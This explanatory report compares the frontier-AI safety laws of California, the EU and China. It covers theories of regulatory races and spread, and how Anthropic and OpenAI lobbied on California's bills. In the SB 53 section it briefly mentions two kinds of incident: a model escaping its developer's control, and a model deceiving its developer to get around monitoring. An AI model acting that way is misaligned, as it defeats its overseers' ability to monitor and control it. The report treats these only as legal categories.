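# AI safety rules in California, the European Union and China, and what makes developers accept them

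## What California, the European Union and China require of AI developers

California, the European Union and China all have laws in force that bind companies offering advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, the large programs behind services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The laws differ in what they require, which companies they cover and how large the penalties are. Because the companies compete across borders, one that delays a product to comply with strict rules may lose customers to a rival under laxer ones. Companies might resist all binding safety rules, accept some on their merits, or accept them only where the same rules bind their rivals.

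People debating AI safety rules often refer to a "race to the bottom", in which governments weaken rules, or firms weaken safeguards, for fear of losing business to less strict rivals. They also refer to a "level playing field", in which competing firms face the same rules. Companies sometimes support regulation only on that condition.

A binding standard is a safety requirement that a public authority can enforce with penalties. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can drop without being punished by any authority. In practice the two overlap. California makes a company's published promises enforceable, and the EU lets companies use a voluntary document to show that they meet a compulsory duty.

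### California: a published plan that the developer must follow

Large American developers were already publishing policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they test models for severe risks and what they do when they find them. California's legislature found this voluntary reporting too uneven to protect the public and made it compulsory in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill.

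California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", according to the statute's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes any later training that adapts the model. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

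The law's concern is catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
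- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework for these risks, publish it on its website, and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the company treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of model weights (the numbers adjusted in training, which a thief would need to copy the model). It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally.

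The statute sets no maximum level of risk. A company can choose a lenient threshold as long as it describes it, and can later loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But a company that does not follow its current framework violates state law.

California requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, but they don't need the state's permission to release it. Smaller frontier developers' reports cover basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of risks from internal use as well, normally every three months.

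Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would probably not count, unless it also deceived its developer in that way or did damage on the catastrophic scale.

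SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers and is at most $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, though penalties for multiple violations can add up.

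SB 53 gives way to any federal law that preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same matter. Under "floor preemption", a federal law overrides only weaker state laws and leaves states free to be stricter. SB 53 itself preempts local rules by barring California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

Newsom has signed two further laws, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. In November 2026 a panel he had convened recommended compulsory independent testing, baseline safety standards set by the state, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The panel would also cut the reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower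 protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. None of these recommendations is law yet.

### The European Union: risk management under a regulator's eye

Chapter V of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is the part that matters for developers of advanced models. It governs general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. The Act uses "provider" for the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of the Act but left the main duties of Chapter V in place.

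The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the regulator; give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are exempt from the first two duties if the licence is free and open and they publish certain technical information. The exemption does not apply to models that present systemic risk.

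Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the procedure. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, however much computing its training took.

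Article 55 places heavier duties on providers of these models. They must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. SB 53 has no direct counterpart to the duty to mitigate. The EU regulator can find a developer's plan inadequate, whereas a Californian developer is liable for departing from the plan it wrote.

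Article 55 is short, and terms such as "state of the art" leave a lot open. The Code of Practice of July 2025, which is separate from the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, supplies the detail. Developers may sign it to show how they comply with the Act, and most of the relevant ones have. A provider that does not sign is still bound by the same duties and must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Signing does not give a provider a legal presumption that it complies. Only a formal European technical standard will do that, once one exists.

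The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Its AI Office supervises the providers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a public answer the Commission gave before those powers took effect, describes technical talks with providers as the tool of first choice. The office can back up the talks by demanding information, and access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission can then request safeguards, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments during talks at this stage, the Commission can make them binding by decision.

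Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer can be fined for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take into account the developer's commitments under a code of practice. For a developer with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's cap on one violation.

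The public sees little of this information. The Act requires the training summary and a list of systemic-risk models to be published, but test results go to regulators under confidentiality rules.

### China: clearance for services that reach the public

China's main text is older than the other two and addresses a different concern. Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They are binding despite the word "interim". According to AGORA's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), they apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content, including through a programming interface. They don't cover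 a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public, however powerful the model is.

Much of the text of the Measures deals with content control. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that the law prohibits, including incitement to subvert the state, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information". They are legally responsible, as producers, for what their service generates. When they discover illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. Other articles resemble European rules in requiring lawful sources for training data, measures against discrimination, protection of personal information, and respect for intellectual property. The Measures set no computing threshold and do not mention biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

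Article 17 is the strongest provision. It covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could sway opinion or bring people together for action. These services must undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file their algorithms with the state. The article does not specify when these steps must happen or mention approval, but in practice the Cyberspace Administration has made them a clearance that chatbots need before public launch. Officials can also inspect a service after launch, and the provider must then explain its training data, its rules for labelling that data and how its algorithms work.

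The 2023 Measures also require providers to label generated images and video under earlier rules on synthetic media. Separate labelling measures, in force since September 2025, added a requirement for hidden markers in a file's data, alongside the labels that users can see. A compulsory national standard sets out the method.

China's national standards are either compulsory, with the prefix GB, or recommended, with the prefix GB/T. The one that deals most directly with AI safety sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services (translated in *National Standard of the People’s Republic of China* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). It is a GB/T standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. But a provider may still need to follow it in practice if officials use it to assess the provider's filing.

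Penalties for violating the Measures come from other statutes, including the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those statutes set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Suspension would probably hurt a company whose business is a public chatbot more than any fine. Mint, an Indian newspaper, contrasts China with the United States in that many of China's safeguards come from the government rather than from companies' promises.

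### The three laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | European Union: AI Act, Chapter V | China: 2023 Measures and related rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law binds | Frontier developers, with most duties on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for systemic-risk models | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public |
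| What triggers the duty | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Placing a model on the EU market; above 10^25 operations the law presumes systemic risk | Offering the service to the public; for assessment and filing, an ability to sway opinion or mobilise people |
| What the company must do before release | Publish a transparency report, at the latest on release; large developers also need a safety framework | Prepare documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary; for systemic-risk models, also notify the Commission, test the model and mitigate risks | Pass a security assessment and file algorithms, where Article 17 applies |
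| What becomes public | Safety framework, transparency report | Summary of training content, list of systemic-risk models | Labels on generated content, the service's intended users and uses |
| Who enforces | Attorney General; the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | Cyberspace Administration and other departments |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Penalties under other laws; warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service |
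| Foreign or relocated firms | No clause on location; the duties follow the training of the model | Covered if the model is on the EU market | Covered if the service reaches the mainland public; the state can block it |

A San Francisco company with revenue of $2 billion and a new model above both computing thresholds would have to publish its own account of the model's dangers and how it plans to manage them to comply with California's rules, and could release the model the same day. If it sells in Europe, it must also be able to satisfy a regulator that its tests and safeguards were adequate, and the regulator may ask to examine the model. It would need the state's approval before offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China, and much of the review would concern what the chatbot says about politics.

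*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while public bodies verify their claims. A developer that already publishes a safety framework gives up little by agreeing to this. It gives up more when an outside authority can reject its judgement, as the European Commission can, and more again when it needs the state's consent to launch, as in China. A company's support for California's SB 53 is therefore weak evidence that it would support the EU's or China's rules.

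### Whether a company can escape by moving

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A non-EU provider must first appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model is open-weight and poses no systemic risk. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the rules also cover models kept in-house if they are used for processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

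China's Measures apply similarly to services from abroad. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which means blocking it. A foreign company that wants to operate in China must also follow the country's rules on foreign investment and get any permits that other laws require.

Unlike the EU and Chinese rules, California's SB 53 applies to any person who trains a frontier model and has no clause on where that person must be. On its wording, a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Texas would still have to produce the same framework and reports. It is less certain that California could enforce these duties against a company with no offices or customers in the state, because the statute does not settle how far a state's power extends.

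A threat to relocate therefore carries less force than it would against a tax or a factory rule. Developers can effectively escape the rules in Europe and China only by withholding their product, which means giup the customers there. The prospect of losing those customers could make a strict rule spread. The California effect, a term that predates AI, is the spread of a strict rule because firms that must meet it in a large market come to favour it elsewhere. When that market is the European Union, this is called the Brussels effect. The spread can happen through de facto convergence, in which firms apply one jurisdiction's rule in other places without being required to, or de jure convergence, in which other governments write a similar rule into their own law.

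The second form has already begun inside the United States, where New York and Illinois have passed frontier-AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these laws and California's all include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. De facto spread depends more on the kind of duty. A company cannot confine a safety framework to California if it publishes the framework on a public website, because people in every country can read it. But it can easily switch on a filter for political content only for users in mainland China.

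## Why strict rules in one place might spread, or might drive firms away

Long before any government regulated AI, scholars disagreed about what happens when one government regulates more strictly than others. One camp expects firms to leave, or to lose business to rivals elsewhere, until the government relaxes its rules. The other expects firms to adapt, apply the strict rule in other markets too, and then ask other governments to copy it. Both assume firms follow their commercial interest.

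### How a strict rule can spread

The standard example for the pessimistic view is American company law. A corporation can get its charter from any state and do business in all of them. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how states relaxed their requirements to compete for charter revenue, and how Delaware won with rules that favour managers. In the 1990s critics of globalisation expected countries to weaken labour and environmental laws in the same way.

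The political scientist David Vogel argued instead in *Trading Up* (1995), a book on consumer and environmental rules, that strict standards can spread from one market to others, which he called the California effect. When a large, rich market sets a strict standard for a product, foreign firms have to meet it to sell there. Once they have paid to redesign the product, they save money by making one version for every market. They then have a reason to want the same standard at home, because competitors that don't export would have to pay to meet it too. Environmental groups also want the stricter law, for their own reasons. Political scientists call such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the preachers and smugglers who both gained from bans on selling alcohol.

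By the end of this process, a firm lobbies for a binding standard because the standard will bind its rivals. This is a form of acceptance, but it depends on the standard applying equally to competitors.

Vogel's argument works better for rules about products than for rules about how firms make them. Steel from a furnace with heavy sulphur emissions is the same as steel from a clean one, so a foreign steelmaker gains nothing by copying another country's emission limits. Vogel and Kagan list three more conditions for strict rules to spread: the strict market should be large compared with the lax one, complying should be cheap compared with the value of access, and the lax country's main export market should be the much stricter one.

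Two trade disputes show how much the cost of changing rules matters. When the European Community moved to ban fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps, Canada tightened its rules, and the United States did so to a lesser degree. When the Community banned beef from cattle treated with hormones, the United States kept its rules because changing them would have cost far more. The fur case also shows that a government can sometimes turn a rule about methods into a condition of sale. The AI Act's testing duty works in much the same way, since it comes with selling a model in Europe.

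Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the theory to the EU. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that market forces alone can turn EU rules into global ones, and she expanded the article into a book with the same title in 2020. A shorter version, Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, sets out five conditions:

- Market size. The more a foreign firm sells in the strict market compared with its sales elsewhere, the more it will spend to stay. An EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but it did affect Japanese and Korean ones.
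- Regulatory capacity. The government needs expert staff and the power to shut out firms that don't comply.
- Strict rules. A firm that meets the strictest rule can usually ignore the laxer ones, so only the strictest can spread in this way.
- Targets that cannot easily leave. Consumers mostly stay where they are, and a firm that wants to sell to them has to follow their government's rules. Capital moves more easily. A high tax on financial transactions, for instance, could send trading to other cities.
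- Products that are costly to split by market. A firm applies the strict rule worldwide only if that is cheaper than keeping separate versions.

Without the last condition, a government controls only what firms sell on its own territory. Sometimes the law makes it impossible for a firm to follow different rules in different markets. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company. US authorities had already cleared the deal, but two companies cannot merge in one place and stay separate in another. More often the obstacle is cost. Dow Chemical announced that everything it produced would meet the EU's chemicals rules, wherever it was sold. By contrast, film distributors can easily sell DVDs coded for different regions, and an employer can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

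Bradford writes that foreign companies would often prefer another rule but comply because losing the market would cost more. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, accuse her of mistaking forced compliance for moral approval. The charge fits some of her later writing better than it fits the 2014 article, but the distinction matters for AI because a developer that follows EU rules everywhere has shown only that it can't afford to lose the European market, not that it supports the rules.

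### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm earns a profit of 5 in a strict market before the cost of meeting a new rule there. Meeting the rule in every market would cost 3. Meeting it only in the strict market would cost 4, including 2 for keeping two versions of the product. Leaving the market would lose the firm its profit of 5. The firm loses least by complying everywhere, so the rule spreads without any other government acting.

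| | Comply everywhere | Comply only in the strict market | Leave the strict market | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 | Comply everywhere |
| Two versions cost only 0.5 | 3 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 5 | Keep two versions |
| Compliance costs more than 5 | 6.5 | 5.5 + 2 = 7.5 | 5 | Leave |

If the firm stays, it chooses the cheaper of two options. Extending compliance to its other markets costs an extra 1 (3 minus 2), and keeping two versions of its product costs 2. If keeping two versions cost less than 1, the firm would split its product and the rule would stay local. Market size matters because it determines the profit at stake. In the starting case, the firm would leave if its profit were 2.5 instead of 5.

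The same rule can spread, stay local or drive firms out, depending on costs that outsiders rarely see. Firms also have a reason to exaggerate these costs while legislators are still deciding.

### A forecast for AI, and what has happened to it

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act. They asked whether a company would stay in Europe and, if so, whether it would offer the European version of its products elsewhere. Based on the Commission's draft of April 2021, they tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread both through companies' own choices and through other governments' laws.

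Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that EU rules would spread through large US technology companies selling "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices. The Commission had estimated that the draft would add 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Few companies would abandon a market as large as Europe over costs of that size. Siegmann and Anderljung thought China's rules were less likely to spread this way, because many companies already make separate products for China.

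Their most useful idea for today's laws is "early forking". If a rule requires a change early in development, a company that wants two versions has to maintain two separate lines of technology from that point on. If the change comes at the end, a second version is cheap. Labels on AI-generated content, for example, are cheap to add, and a company could add them only in Europe as easily as everywhere.

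Later writers have been more doubtful that the EU's AI Act will spread. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that companies can easily adapt AI applications to different markets, as they already do with many smartphone apps. Customers can also switch models more easily than they can leave a social network, so he expects many suppliers instead of a few giants. He also finds that the Act mostly prescribes procedures and leaves many standards open, which gives other governments little definite to copy. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, also expects the Act to have limited reach as a global standard.

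Crum's point about splitting is strong for applications but weaker for the models they run on. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Europe. If an EU duty changes how a company trains its model, customers everywhere will get the changed model. Similarly, a company that has safety-tested a model for Europe already has the results when it launches elsewhere. But a company can limit a filter, a usage restriction or a delayed launch to one market. Some parts of the Act could therefore spread while others stay in Europe.

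The EU's preference for strict rules has also become less certain. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes a "Washington Pull" towards the more permissive American approach. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European officials that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to the EU's digital rules. Bradford had argued that foreign governments could do little about the EU's power to set rules, but a tariff threat can put pressure on EU lawmakers. It doesn't change the market mechanism that spreads EU rules abroad.

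The Digital Omnibus of 2026 then postponed the compliance deadlines for high-risk systems. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the reform more cosmetic than real and argues that it mainly bought time. Because of the delay, the part of the forecast that Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident about remains largely untested.

### Why a race could weaken safeguards

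A company that expects the first developer of very powerful AI to win most of the reward may care more about the months it loses by following a rule than about the rule's cost. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to develop such AI first.

Each team in the model has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

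If there is no disaster, the winning team gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity" and runs from 0 to 1. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains that enmity describes how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory. A firm thinks them equally bad when e = 1 and doesn't mind who wins when e = 0.

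Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − L. Overtaking is then worth about s − L to the runner-up, and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will overtake if s − L > s(1 − e), or equivalently if s > L/e. To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety level at or below L/e.

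With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A larger lead has the same effect. The lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams. If each team's capability is drawn at random from the same range, with all values equally likely, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

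*Racing to the precipice* concludes that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it finds that information can also increase the danger, because a team that knows its rival's position knows how much safety it has to give up to win.

The effect of a legal minimum on the race depends on which teams it binds. Suppose the lead is still 0.2 and enmity is still 1, and the law requires a safety level of at least 0.3. If the law binds both teams, the runner-up cannot go below 0.3, so the leader can raise its level to 0.5 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50%. If the law binds only the leader, the runner-up wins with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A much higher minimum for the leader alone could reduce the danger, because the runner-up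 could win without cutting safety so much, but the leader would still lose. In this model, a leading company does better under a common rule than under no rule, and worse under a rule that binds it alone.

How far this applies to real companies depends on the model's assumptions, which are that the race happens once, the winner takes everything, precautions always slow a team down, and a disaster hurts every team equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes the assumption about who is hurt. In its basic model, developers that ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. Such a company has a reason to be careful even if no law binds its rivals. Real AI accidents could be of either kind, since a chatbot that embarrasses its maker mostly hurts the maker, while a model that helped someone build a biological weapon could hurt everyone.

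Newer theoretical models also complicate the result on information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) on two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and they find it harder to hold a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. Theory therefore gives no single answer on laws, such as California's, that force firms to disclose what their AI models can do. Disclosure might show a firm how many precautions it can drop, but it might also let two firms that would both rather slow down check on each other.

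### When a firm would accept a standard

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A firm accepts a standard if

b > c + (1 − q)d

Here b is the firm's benefit from the standard, c is its cost of complying, d is what it would lose to its rivals if the standard bound none of them, and q is the share of rivals the standard binds. The benefit could include customers' trust, a lower risk of disaster or protection from a harsher law.

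With invented values of b = 6, c = 3 and d = 10, the firm refuses if the standard binds no rivals, because the right-hand side is 13. If the standard binds half of them, the right-hand side is 8 and the firm still refuses. It accepts only if 6 is greater than 3 + 10(1 − q), so q must exceed 0.7.

A firm's acceptance depends on its rivals only when b is greater than c but less than c + d. With c at 3, if b is 2, the firm refuses even when the standard binds every rival, because compliance costs more than it brings. If b is 6 and d is 2, the firm accepts the standard even when its rivals are not bound, because 6 is more than 3 + 2.

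It is hard to tell from a firm's statements whether it objects to any standard or only to one that doesn't bind its rivals. A firm that would refuse any standard can still say it would accept one that bound everybody, and it risks nothing by saying so as long as no such standard is likely. Its behaviour after the law has bound its rivals is better evidence, because a firm that meant what it said should then stop objecting.

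The rule is a simplification. A single close competitor may matter more than ten distant ones, so q should weight rivals by how much business they could take. The benefit may also grow as the standard binds more rivals. For example, if the main benefit is a lower risk of disaster, a firm gains little from its own care while a careless rival is winning. A large firm may also welcome a standard because smaller rivals will struggle to pay for it, in which case its support is weak evidence that the standard makes anyone safer.

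### Three arguments about harm to local firms

Opponents of a strict local rule often say it will hurt local firms, but they can mean three different things, each of which depends on a different assumption.

Critics of California's vetoed AI bill warned in 2024 that firms would relocate. Relocating makes sense only if it lets a firm escape the rule and costs less than complying. A firm can escape a rule that depends on where it is based, such as Delaware's company law, but not one that depends on where it sells, such as the EU's AI Act. Even where a move would work, factories, staff and suppliers can make it expensive. Spar and Yoffie (2000), cited by Vogel and Kagan, expect a race to the bottom mainly where products are similar, rules differ a lot between countries, and firms have little money tied up in their present location and can move cheaply.

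Another argument is that compliance costs too much. The cost puts local firms at a disadvantage only if it burdens them more than their competitors. A rule on everything sold in a market also binds foreign sellers, but local firms may still suffer more if they depend more on that market, or if they are smaller and the cost is fixed. A hypothetical fixed cost of $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.02% for one with $10 billion.

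The complaint that American states' AI laws differ is a version of this argument. It also depends on companies being unable to satisfy all the laws by meeting the strictest one, which is sometimes the case. Bradford notes that if one government is stricter on one point and another is stricter on a second, a firm that can't offer a different version of its product in each place has to satisfy both, and so works to a higher standard than either government asked for.

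The remaining argument is that customers will go to foreign rivals. This requires that the rivals can sell to the same customers without following the rule, and that the rule makes the local product slower to arrive, worse or more expensive by enough for customers to care. If the rule covers imports, rivals must follow it inside the strict market, but they may not have to elsewhere. Even if a European rule also binds American companies in Europe, a European developer could lose sales in Brazil to American companies that offer a less restricted version there.

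### What environmental rules did to firms

Environmental law offers the best statistical evidence, because for half a century some governments have regulated pollution more strictly than others. In 2002 Vogel and Kagan reported that studies of American states and of countries had all found that stricter rules had little effect on where firms located. One reason was that compliance costs were modest for most firms.

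Later research found clearer but mostly small effects. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed this work in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* and concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, employment, productivity and the opening of new plants in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with other influences on trade and investment. Strict rules also encouraged firms to invent cleaner technology, but the gains generally didn't cover the firms' costs.

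The largest figures come from comparisons within one country. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) compared American counties that faced strict controls under the Clean Air Act with counties that did not. Over 15 years, polluting industries in the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output relative to those elsewhere. Some of the production probably moved to the laxer counties, so the national loss was smaller. Moving between American counties is also easier than moving abroad, because a factory keeps its customers, its currency and most of its legal obligations.

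Effects across borders look smaller. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, found that the same law led the American multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and foreign output by 9%. Sato and Dechezleprêtre (2015), in *Asymmetric Industrial Energy Prices and International Trade*, found that a 10% increase in the gap between two countries' industrial energy prices raised imports by about 0.2%. So some relocation does happen, but it has not been on a scale that would make strict regulation impossible.

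The evidence for upward spread is also limited. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) used data from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states followed California in what their industries spent on reducing pollution. It found that California had at most a minor influence. Much of that spending was on factories, where Vogel's theory predicts little spread, so the result doesn't show whether California had more influence on products such as cars. The essays in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* reported some movement towards stricter standards around the world, though rules continued to differ.

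These studies are only a rough guide to AI. Most concern rules on factories, which a firm can escape by producing elsewhere. An AI developer with customers in Europe or China cannot escape the rules there by moving its work. However, a steelmaker that installs a filter loses a little profit each year, while an AI developer that delays a model by three months may find that a rival has already released a better one, a kind of loss that studies of pollution costs don't measure. The environmental studies also relied on comparisons across thousands of plants, which are impossible with only a handful of frontier developers.

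The studies also measure what firms did after a rule took effect, so they miss rules that governments never adopted. Vogel and Kagan accept that governments may avoid stricter rules for fear of losing business, even if the fear is unwarranted. A company's threat to leave can sway a legislature whether or not the company would follow through.

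## California: the vetoed bill of 2024 and the law of 2025

California's legislature has passed two bills on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Senator Scott Wiener, whose San Francisco district is home to the best-known developers, wrote both. Many of the same companies and trade groups lobbied on both bills, so comparing their reactions helps show whether they objected to any binding standard or only to an expensive one.

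### What the vetoed bill would have required

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised the bill's duties in its analysis of the later bill. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely, which became known as a "kill switch". Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and make reasonable efforts to prevent this. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required developers to hire outside auditors, and operators of large computing clusters to check whether customers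 meant to train a covered model.

A first violation could cost a developer 10% of what it had spent on computing power to train the model, and a repeat violation 30%. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the bill's duties before any harm had occurred. If someone misused a model to cause a catastrophe, the developer could share the liability, and the quality of its safety protocol would count for or against it.

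SB 53 does not include SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing dangerous models. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided that a developer had misjudged its own model.

### Two developers, one text, opposite verdicts

In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, told a legislative committee that the company would support SB 1047 only with large changes. Anthropic (2024) accepted that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, but it objected mainly to the state enforcing safety standards before any harm had happened. Anthropic said its own safety framework had taken months to draft and was still ambiguous in many places when the company first applied it to a product. State agencies with no experience of building frontier models might therefore require the wrong precautions.

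Anthropic proposed that developers publish a safety plan whose contents they chose themselves. Before a disaster, the state would generally punish companies only for having no plan, lying about it or not following it. After a disaster, a company would share the liability if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm.

The legislature adopted some of these changes in August. It dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom in a letter that the company now believed the revised bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic considered the burden feasible for a company like itself, but still disliked the rules on auditors and the short deadline for reporting incidents.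 Amodei would have preferred federal rules in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks because they had the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies. He added that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere".

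The bill would have bound both companies equally, so fear of being the only one bound cannot explain why they disagreed. OpenAI's preference for federal rules might explain the disagreement, but the federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported dealt with an AI safety institute, research computing and education. As he described them, none would have imposed a binding standard on OpenAI.

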